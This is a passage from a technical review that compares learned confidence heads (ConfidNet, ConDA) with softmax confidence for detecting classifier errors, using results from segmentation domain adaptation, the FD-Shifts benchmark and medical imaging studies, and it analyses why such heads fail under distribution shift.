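ConDA beats MCP in all five rows, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but in four of them self-training with MCP already provides most of the improvement over the original network. On GTA5 to Cityscapes with AdvEnt, for example, MCP gains 3.5 points and ConDA adds another 0.9. Some of the 3.5 points may not come from self-training, because in some experiments Corbière also altered the source images to look more like the target images.

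Corbière also compared the two methods while keeping between 70% and 90% of the target pixels, and ConDA's pseudo-labels were more accurate than MCP's throughout this range. In the AdvEnt experiment, ConDA also kept slightly more pixels, 82.0% compared with 80.5%.

### Which parts of ConDA matter?

Corbière and colleagues also tested the head with and without the discriminator and the multi-scale design. These are the mIoU values on GTA5 to Cityscapes:

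| Head | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Single scale | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Multiple scales | 48.5 | 49.9 |

The discriminator adds 1.4 points with either head, and the multi-scale design adds 0.9 with or without the discriminator.

The basic ConfidNet head scores 47.6%, below the 49.0% that self-training achieved with MCP. Adding either the discriminator or the multi-scale design alone doesn't beat MCP, but adding both does. So on this benchmark, regressing TCP on source images didn't by itself produce better pseudo-labels than the softmax probabilities did. ConDA's advantage depends on two additions that have little to do with TCP. They might also help a head trained on correctness labels, but Corbière and colleagues don't report that comparison.

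The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. In their text, Corbière and colleagues write that adding the discriminator to the multi-scale head gains 0.8 points, not 1.4, and that adding the multi-scale head to the discriminator gains 0.3, not 0.9. The 0.8 and 0.3 would be correct if the full model had scored 49.3%. They may come from an earlier run, in which case the result varied by 0.6 points and ConDA's lead over MCP was once only 0.3.

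### Why trains disappeared

ConDA scored 0.0% on trains, so the retrained network labelled no train pixels correctly. AdvEnt, which ConDA started from, scored only 1.7% on its own. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) reports 0.1% for a network trained only on the game images.

Self-training can make this problem worse. If the first network labels most trains "bus", its confident wrong predictions become pseudo-labels, while the few correct train predictions probably score too low to pass the threshold. The new network is then trained on images where real trains are mostly labeled "bus".

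Some other methods handle rare classes better. CBST, which balances the classes among its pseudo-labels, scored 16.0% on trains, and the related MRKLD scored 26.9%. With 19 classes, raising ConDA's score on trains from 0 to 26.9% would add 1.4 points to its mIoU, more than its lead over MCP. Trains make up so few pixels that this failure barely affects overall pseudo-label accuracy.

### Should source and target confidence maps look alike?

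Corbière and colleagues argue that confidence estimation should be invariant to the change of domain, which is reasonable if it means that the same features should imply the same confidence in both domains. But the discriminator compares the confidence maps themselves. These should look alike only if the classifier is about equally reliable on images from both domains, in which case there would be much less need for domain adaptation.

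Suppose that the average TCP is 0.88 on source images and 0.72 on target images. If the head learns the source average correctly and the discriminator forces the target average to match it, the target scores will be 0.16 too high on average. More generally, with $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ for the two averages, perfect matching puts a lower limit on the head's mean squared error on target images:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[(C - \mathrm{TCP})^2\right] \ge (\mu_s - \mu_t)^2$$

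In the example this is about 0.026, however good the head is otherwise.

Selecting pseudo-labels depends on the ranking of the scores, so raising every score by the same amount would do no harm if the threshold rose equally. A more serious risk is that matching raises scores most where the network is wrong. Suppose the network often misclassifies a kind of paving that appears in the real streets but never in the game. An accurate confidence map would have a large area of low scores there, unlike any source map. The discriminator could use this area to recognise the target image, so the head could lower its loss by raising its confidence there.

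Matching could also help because the head has never been trained on labelled real photographs. An unfamiliar texture might produce scattered low scores on a road that the network classifies correctly. Source maps are probably more regular, with low scores along the edges of objects and high scores inside them, and the discriminator would push the target maps towards this pattern. The adversarial term has a small weight, so the match is only partial.

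The gain of 1.4 points suggests that the benefits outweighed the harm in adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. But Corbière and colleagues measured pseudo-label accuracy only for the full ConDA head and MCP. The Cityscapes training images have labels, so they could have compared the target scores with the real TCP, with and without the discriminator. This would show whether matching improves confidence estimates when the classifier is less accurate on the target domain.

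### Where the benchmark stands now

Researchers still use the GTA5 to Cityscapes benchmark, but ConDA's 49.9% is no longer competitive. MIC, which Hoyer and colleagues introduced in 2023, reached 75.9% with a transformer instead of ConDA's older convolutional network. MIC hides parts of each target image and trains the network to predict pseudo-labels made from the complete image.

More recent work builds on large pretrained vision models. *Rein++* (2025) keeps such a model frozen and trains only a small added module and the segmentation decoder, using training components from MIC and two earlier methods, DACS and DAFormer. It reports gains over MIC of 8.0 points when adapting from Cityscapes to bad weather and 11.3 points to night scenes. *ICM* (2026) still uses MIC as a strong baseline, but with features from DINOv3, a vision model pretrained without labels.

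Pseudo-labels remain common, but the methods that use them don't seem to include a trained confidence head. DACS, DAFormer and MIC use MCP, weighting an image's pseudo-labels by the share of its pixels whose top probability exceeds a threshold. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also starts from high-confidence pseudo-labels, but argues that they cover too little of the image. It refines these labels with SAM, a pretrained model that outlines objects, and uses DINOv3 to help with rare classes. In adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, this added 1.3 points to a strong baseline, slightly more than ConDA added to MCP.

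*Uncertainty-Gated Region-Level Retrieval for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2025) identifies unreliable regions without retraining the segmentation network. It selects the most uncertain 25% of regions by mutual information, a measure of how much repeated predictions disagree, and compares them with similar regions in stored images. A confidence head would seem a natural way to find the unreliable regions, but the paper does not use one for this.

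ConDA needs a fixed segmentation network while its head trains, which makes it hard to combine with methods such as MIC. These methods update the network that produces the pseudo-labels throughout training, so the TCP targets would keep changing. A head could train alongside that network on the labelled source images, but it would have to improve on MCP by enough to justify the extra work.

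## Does the advantage hold in independent tests and when the data change?

Independent tests only partly confirm ConfidNet's advantage. On the CIFAR photographs that Corbière and colleagues used, another research group also found that ConfidNet ranks errors better than MCP. On other datasets, ConfidNet ranged from much better than MCP to much worse. In two benchmarks that included ConfidNet, no method consistently beat MCP.

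### How FD-Shifts compares confidence scores

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared ConfidNet with MCP and ten other scores on six image datasets. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, also measures how well each score detects errors after a distribution shift, when the test images differ from the training images.

They rank methods by AURC rather than AUROC because some methods retrain the classifier and so change which errors it makes. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and a confidence score detects its errors with an AUROC of 0.85. Another method retrains the classifier and causes 100 extra errors, all of which score below every correct prediction. The AUROC rises to about 0.93, although the classifier makes twice as many errors. AURC gets worse because it depends on the number of errors as well as their order.

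ConfidNet doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so AUROC compares it fairly with MCP when both use the same classifier. In FD-Shifts, they sometimes use different classifiers, because Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to decide, for each score, whether to train the classifier with dropout. On two datasets, CIFAR-100 and iWildCam, Jaeger and colleagues chose dropout for ConfidNet but not for MCP.

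The benchmark covers several kinds of shift. Corruptions are 15 types of image damage, each at five strengths. With unseen subclasses, the test images belong to a known class but show varieties of it that were missing from the training set, such as certain breeds of ape. Jaeger and colleagues also count images from new cameras or hospitals as unseen subclasses. With new classes, the images belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on.

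They conclude that none of the methods from the literature beats the softmax baseline across this range. In every test except those with new classes, either MCP or its average over 50 dropout passes had the best or nearly the best AURC. The averaged version takes 50 times as much computation.

### Errors on familiar classes

The results differ greatly between datasets, which the overall verdict does not show. This table compares ConfidNet with MCP wherever the test images belong to known classes. AURC values are multiplied by 1,000, and accuracy and AUROC are in percent.

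| Data | Shift | Accuracy: MCP / ConfidNet | AURC: MCP | AURC: ConfidNet | AUROC: MCP | AUROC: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 94.3 / 94.3 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | corruptions | 72.8 / 72.8 | 93.0 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 75.1 / 73.3 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | corruptions | 47.4 / 44.9 | 289 | 290 | about 80 | 84.6 |
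| CIFAR-100 | unseen subclasses | 56.5 / 55.0 | 230 | 232 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| SVHN | none | 96.1 / 96.1 | 4.85 | 4.81 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| BREEDS | none | 92.7 / 92.7 | 8.19 | 8.30 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| BREEDS | unseen subclasses | 63.6 / 63.6 | 175 | 176 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| CAMELYON | none | 94.0 / 94.0 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| CAMELYON | new hospital | 73.9 / 73.9 | 143 | 132 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| iWildCam | none | 76.2 / 76.0 | 62.3 | 143 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
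| iWildCam | new cameras | 73.2 / 70.0 | 69.5 | 144 | 90.3 | 77.9 |

BREEDS groups ImageNet photographs into 13 broad categories, CAMELYON contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet beats MCP on both measures, and its AUROC lead grows from 0.5 points on clean images to 1.3 on corrupted ones. Compared with MCP on the same classifier, ConfidNet therefore does generalise to corruptions here, although Jaeger and colleagues write that it fails to. Their statement fits a comparison with Monte Carlo dropout better, which has an AURC of 81.4 on the corrupted images. Dropout also raises accuracy on these images to 75.0%, but its AUROC of 86.6% is lower than ConfidNet's.

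ConfidNet and MCP perform almost identically on BREEDS and SVHN, as one would expect if ConfidNet's head had mostly learned to copy MCP. The BREEDS classifier trained for 300 passes through the data, so it may have made few training errors for the head to learn from, although the published results don't include its training accuracy.

ConfidNet's best result is on CAMELYON, where it halves the AURC. The classifier there trained for only five passes, so it had less opportunity to memorise its training images and probably still got many of them wrong.

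### The same classifier or the best system?

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet has a higher AUROC than MCP but also a higher (worse) AURC. Its AURC is worse because its classifier is less accurate. The excess AURC, which adjusts for accuracy, is about 36 for MCP and 33 for ConfidNet, so ConfidNet ranks its classifier's errors slightly better.

A separate test of numerical precision by Jaeger and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. It includes MCP's results for a CIFAR-100 classifier with 73.26% accuracy, apparently the dropout-trained one that ConfidNet used. With this classifier, MCP has an AURC of 77.4 and an AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 72.7 and 88.9% for ConfidNet. ConfidNet's AUROC gain of 1.6 points is a little larger than the 1.3 points that Corbière and colleagues measured.

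ConfidNet is therefore the better choice for someone who has to keep the dropout-trained classifier. If they can also choose the classifier, MCP with the more accurate classifier is better, because its AURC of 70.2 is lower than ConfidNet's 72.7.

The same distinction applies to Monte Carlo dropout, which Jaeger and colleagues describe as superior to ConfidNet on clean images from both CIFAR sets. Dropout is better as a complete system, with an AURC of 5.23 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 on CIFAR-100, but its advantage comes from fewer errors, as in the original CIFAR-100 experiment. Its excess AURC is about 3.7 on CIFAR-10, the same as ConfidNet's, and about 34 on CIFAR-100, compared with 33 for ConfidNet.

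Using a newer metric doesn't change the order. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also report AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues introduced in 2024 to correct weaknesses of AURC. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, instead of only the accepted ones, and averages the result over all levels of coverage. For an error rate $r$, this gives:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = r(1-r)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \frac{r^2}{2}$$

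On CIFAR-100, the formula gives about 0.057 for ConfidNet, 0.061 for MCP on the same classifier, and 0.055 for MCP on the more accurate classifier.

### The failure on iWildCam

ConfidNet's worst result is on the ordinary iWildCam test images, which involve no deliberate shift. Its AUROC there is 70.8%, the lowest of the twelve scores and 18 points below MCP's. The classifier isn't the cause of the low score, because MCP reaches 87.5% on what appears to be the same dropout-trained network. On images from new cameras, ConfidNet's AUROC rises to 77.9% but is still the lowest of the twelve.

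Too little training may help explain the iWildCam result, but it can't be the whole explanation. Jaeger and colleagues trained the head for five passes on iWildCam and fine-tuned it for three, compared with 200 and 20 on the CIFAR sets. But the CAMELYON head did very well with only three passes and one of fine-tuning. If the heads used the same batch sizes as the classifiers, the iWildCam head had about 41,000 updates before fine-tuning and the CAMELYON head about 28,000. Still, telling many species apart may require longer training than judging tissue samples.

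The learning rates may also have been unsuitable. For every dataset, Jaeger and colleagues kept the values that Corbière and colleagues chose for their own, much smaller networks and images. This is a fair test of the published recipe, but it doesn't show how well a head tuned for iWildCam would do.

ConfidNet slightly outperformed MCP in a second iWildCam experiment, which makes its poor performance at finding ordinary errors more puzzling. Jaeger and colleagues trained new classifiers on 60% of the classes and tested whether each score could separate correctly classified images from images of the missing classes. ConfidNet reached an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 85.5% for MCP, so a ConfidNet head can learn something useful from these photographs.

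### Images from unknown classes

An unfamiliar image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so every prediction for it is an error. Jaeger and colleagues exclude errors on familiar images from this test, so it measures only whether unfamiliar images get lower scores than correctly classified familiar ones. The last column shows results for an alternative score that the classifier already computes, the largest logit before the softmax. All values are AURC multiplied by 1,000.

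| Training data | Unfamiliar images | MCP | ConfidNet | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 226 | 224 | 221 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 429 | 427 | 421 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 198 | 197 | 191 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 312 | 321 | 318 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 533 | 552 | 544 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 321 | 285 | 270 |
| SVHN | held-out digits | 132 | 132 | 131 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
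| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 55.7 | 55.8 | 52.9 |
| iWildCam | held-out classes | 217 | 214 | 240 |

These values are high because unfamiliar images make up much of each test set. When CIFAR-100 images are mixed with correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, 54% of the predictions are errors by definition, and even a perfect ranking would score 184.

ConfidNet is within three points of MCP in eight of the eleven rows. Its one large improvement is on TinyImageNet images with the CIFAR-100 classifier, but most of it seems to come from the classifier, since entropy computed from the same dropout-trained network scored 289, almost as good as ConfidNet's 285. The largest logit does better than ConfidNet in ten of the eleven rows and requires no extra network.

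This result is unsurprising given how ConfidNet learns. Its ideal output is the sum of $q_k p_k$ over the known classes. For an image from an unknown class, every real probability $q_k$ is zero, so the ideal output is also zero. But every training image belongs to a known class, so the head is never trained on such a case. It can give an unfamiliar image a low score only if the image resembles familiar ones that are hard to classify.

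Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer newer evidence that different scores work better for finding errors and for finding unfamiliar images. They compared 22 scores on classifiers trained on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They evaluated ordinary errors separately and sorted the datasets of unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images. For each setting, they used statistical tests to find the scores they couldn't distinguish from the best one.

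For detecting ordinary errors on VGG-13, a convolutional network, the best-performing scores included MCP, GEN (another score computed from the softmax probabilities) and learned confidence heads. For unfamiliar images similar to the training data, the largest logit and the energy score performed best. For less similar images, scores based on where an image's features lie relative to the classes did better.

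This is mildly encouraging for ConfidNet, because learned heads were among the best at the task it was designed for. But MCP was in the same leading group, so the learned heads did not beat it. They also came from three methods, only one of which uses TCP. In addition, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the name "ConfidNet" for a training setup that adds a head to an ordinary cross-entropy classifier, so a good result for energy in that setup, for example, does not show that ConfidNet's own score works well.

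### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets. The datasets contained images of colon tissue, images of kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. The classifiers were ResNets with 18 or 50 layers.

Jaeger and colleagues adopted AURC because it depends on the classifier's accuracy, and Bernhardt and colleagues rejected it for the same reason. They instead used AUROC and the share of errors accepted at a threshold that accepts 80% of correct predictions. Where possible, they also tested all the scores on the same classifier, which should suit ConfidNet.

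No method beat MCP consistently across the datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues note that this includes computationally demanding methods such as ConfidNet, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They plot five training runs for each method but don't list ConfidNet's values, so its gains and losses are hard to quantify precisely.

However, the benchmark tested ConfidNet without fine-tuning the encoder. Fine-tuning provided most of the gain with VGG-16, so if medical ResNets behave similarly, the benchmark omitted the most important stage.

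It is also unclear which checkpoint Bernhardt and colleagues used. They write that they kept the version of the head with the lowest AUPR-error on the validation images, but higher values are better, so they probably meant "highest". If they did keep the lowest, their results would understate how well ConfidNet works.

The X-ray and retina tasks, which have only two classes, raise a further problem. Bernhardt and colleagues set the decision threshold so that 20% of the negative validation images were classified as positive, instead of picking the class with the larger probability. This threshold need not be 0.5.

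Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the classifier gives an X-ray a 0.4 probability of pneumonia, so it predicts pneumonia. If the patient has pneumonia, the prediction is right and TCP is 0.4. If the patient doesn't, the prediction is wrong and TCP is 0.6. The error gets the higher target, which is the reverse of what the head should learn. The same happens for every image whose probability lies between the threshold and 0.5. TCP's guarantees don't apply here because they assume that the classifier picks its most probable class. Correctness labels would avoid the problem because they record whether the prediction made with that threshold is right.

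How much harm this did depends on how far the thresholds were from 0.5. It is no reason to dismiss the results on the other four datasets, where the classifier picks the top class as usual.

One of those four, the breast ultrasound dataset, has only 780 images, 20% of them for testing. At 74% accuracy, the classifier gets about 41 test images wrong. With so few errors, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing two scores on the same images cancels some of this noise, but gains as small as those on CIFAR would still be very hard to detect.

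Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a later medical benchmark by Bungert and colleagues (2023), which included distribution shifts. Again, no score beat MCP across all sources of failure.

### Training choices that change the result

Jaeger and colleagues, the FD-Shifts team, trained ConfidNet differently from Corbière and colleagues, but this doesn't seem to have made much difference on the CIFAR sets. Jaeger's team also used VGG-13 instead of VGG-16, with a different learning-rate schedule and an augmentation that hides part of each training image. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 5.7%, compared with about 9% in the original experiments, and ConfidNet's AUROC gain was 0.5 points instead of 0.9. A better classifier doesn't always reduce ConfidNet's advantage, though, since their CIFAR-100 classifier was also more accurate than the original, yet the gain on the same classifier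 was slightly larger.

They also changed how to choose the final version of the head. Corbière kept the version with the best AUPR-error on 5,000 validation images. Jaeger and colleagues had only 1,000, which contain about 57 errors at a 5.7% error rate. They found that AUPR-error varied a lot from one pass to the next, so the version that scored best could have done so by luck. Keeping the last version worked better on CIFAR-10, and they did this throughout the benchmark.

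This choice probably helped ConfidNet, so it can't explain the less favourable conclusion. Jaeger and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, which Bernhardt and colleagues did not. Jaeger and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Corbière and colleagues mainly because they tested more datasets and compared complete systems by AURC. On the original datasets, their AUROC results largely agree with those of Corbière and colleagues.

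### Transformers and vision-language models

Both benchmarks tested ConfidNet only on convolutional networks. Neither included a vision-language model, which classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. The ImageNet study by Luo and colleagues trained TCP predictors with a vision transformer, but only for one pass through the data, and the predictors ranked errors poorly.

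FD-Shifts includes MCP on a vision transformer that Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned for each dataset. Changing the classifier helped far more than adding ConfidNet did. On CIFAR-100, MCP's AURC fell from 70.2 with VGG-13 to 14.2 with the transformer, mostly because accuracy rose from 75.1% to 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 5.62 to 0.95. The transformer did worse on iWildCam, where MCP's AURC rose from 62.3 to 86.1.

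A transformer could be harder for a TCP head to improve on, because the head would have few training examples with low TCP. At 98.8% accuracy, the CIFAR-10 transformer makes only about 108 errors on the 9,000 test images, and its error rate is probably even lower on its training images.

Numerical precision causes a second difficulty. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. With two classes, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Predictions with gaps of 18 and 25 then tie, although the second is more confident. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions. MCP's AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers but 85.9% with 32-bit ones.

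A new score could therefore appear to beat MCP by nine points only because the researchers computed MCP at the usual precision. Rounding is unlikely to explain ConfidNet's original gains, because it had almost no effect on AUROC for the convolutional networks, even on SVHN, where it was most common.

The result also suggests a limit of regressing TCP. On the transformer, much of MCP's ability to find errors lies in tiny differences between probabilities very close to 1. These differences barely affect squared error, so predicting 0.9999 when the target is 0.999999 adds only about 0.00000001 to the loss. A head would have to make up for the lost detail with other signs of error in the features. Neither benchmark tests this, but it is a reason not to assume that gains on VGG networks will carry over to transformers.

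### Why a head can fail on new data

A shift in the data can harm a confidence head by producing features unlike any in the training data, for which the training loss doesn't determine the head's output. It can also change how often the classifier is right on inputs with familiar features.

The second effect follows from the formula for the ideal output. With a frozen encoder, the classifier gives the same probabilities $p_k(h)$ whenever it produces the features $h$, but the real class probabilities $q_k(h)$ can change. The score that was ideal on the old data is then too high by:

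$$c_{\text{old}}(h) - c_{\text{new}}(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(q_k^{\text{old}}(h) - q_k^{\text{new}}(h)\right) p_k(h)$$

Suppose dark, blurry photographs from wildlife cameras all produce the same features, and the classifier gives them 0.9 for deer and 0.1 for boar. At the original locations, 90% of these photographs show deer, so the ideal score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. At a new location only 20% do, so the ideal score falls to 0.26, but the head still outputs 0.82 because it receives the same features.

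MCP is similarly wrong here, since it is 0.9 at both locations. But a head can do worse than MCP because it has learned corrections that may hold only for the original data. If predictions on snowy photographs were often wrong at the original locations, the head may have learned to lower their scores by 0.2. At a new location where snow causes no trouble, a right prediction on a snowy photograph with an MCP of 0.90 would then score 0.70. A wrong prediction on a photograph without snow and with an MCP of 0.80 would keep its score and rank higher, whereas MCP would rank the two correctly.

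This could explain why the raga head of Singh and colleagues did far worse than MCP on a second collection of recordings. Kalita and Singh found a similar limit with their score based on small image changes. Its gain on noisy images didn't transfer to kinds of shift absent from training.

The learned corrections can also partly transfer to changed data. On CAMELYON, ConfidNet's AUROC lead over MCP shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4 on images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10, the lead grew when the images were corrupted, perhaps because the signs of a hard image, such as an unclear outline, are similar in clean and corrupted photographs.

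When the data change, a threshold chosen on the original data may no longer be suitable, even if the scores still rank correct predictions above errors. On CIFAR-10, corrupting the images raised the average gap between ConfidNet's scores and the classifier's accuracy from 0.02 to 0.11, and the gap for MCP from 0.03 to 0.16. Both methods' scores therefore became less reliable as probabilities, although ConfidNet's remained more reliable than MCP's.

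After the shift, a larger share of the predictions a user accepts can be wrong, even if the score separates errors from correct predictions as well as before. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions and 45% of errors, both before and after the shift. At the clean CIFAR-10 error rate of 5.7%, about 2.8% of the accepted predictions are wrong. At the corrupted error rate of 27.2%, 15% are wrong.

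Jaeger and colleagues tested for this problem with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to choose thresholds that should keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The error rate stayed below this limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it as the images were corrupted more heavily. With a stricter statistical safety margin, the limit held up to stronger corruption. ConDA's adversarial loss is meant to adapt the head itself using unlabelled images, but without labels a user can't check whether the adapted scores are right.

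### Where ConfidNet still wins

ConfidNet ranks errors better in FD-Shifts than the overall verdict suggests. Its AUROC is higher than MCP's in 14 of the 23 tests and the highest of all twelve confidence scores in seven, which are the clean and shifted tests with known classes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CAMELYON. By AURC, it beats MCP in ten tests, ties in one and loses in twelve. It has the best AURC of the twelve scores in only one test, on images from the new CAMELYON hospital.

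ConfidNet makes most sense when the classifier can't be changed. For example, a hospital might use an approved tissue classifier that it isn't allowed to retrain, which rules out improving its accuracy or changing its regularisation. In pairs of one right and one wrong prediction on the clean CAMELYON images, MCP gives the wrong prediction the higher score 10.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for ConfidNet. Monte Carlo dropout takes far more computation, and its rate is 9.4% (an AUROC of 90.6%).

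The iWildCam result is a reason to compare the head with MCP on labelled images from the place where the head will be used. A small sample is enough to detect a loss as large as the 18 points on iWildCam, since with 100 errors and many correct predictions, an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of roughly one to two points. Confirming a one-point gain, as on CIFAR, would take many more labelled errors.
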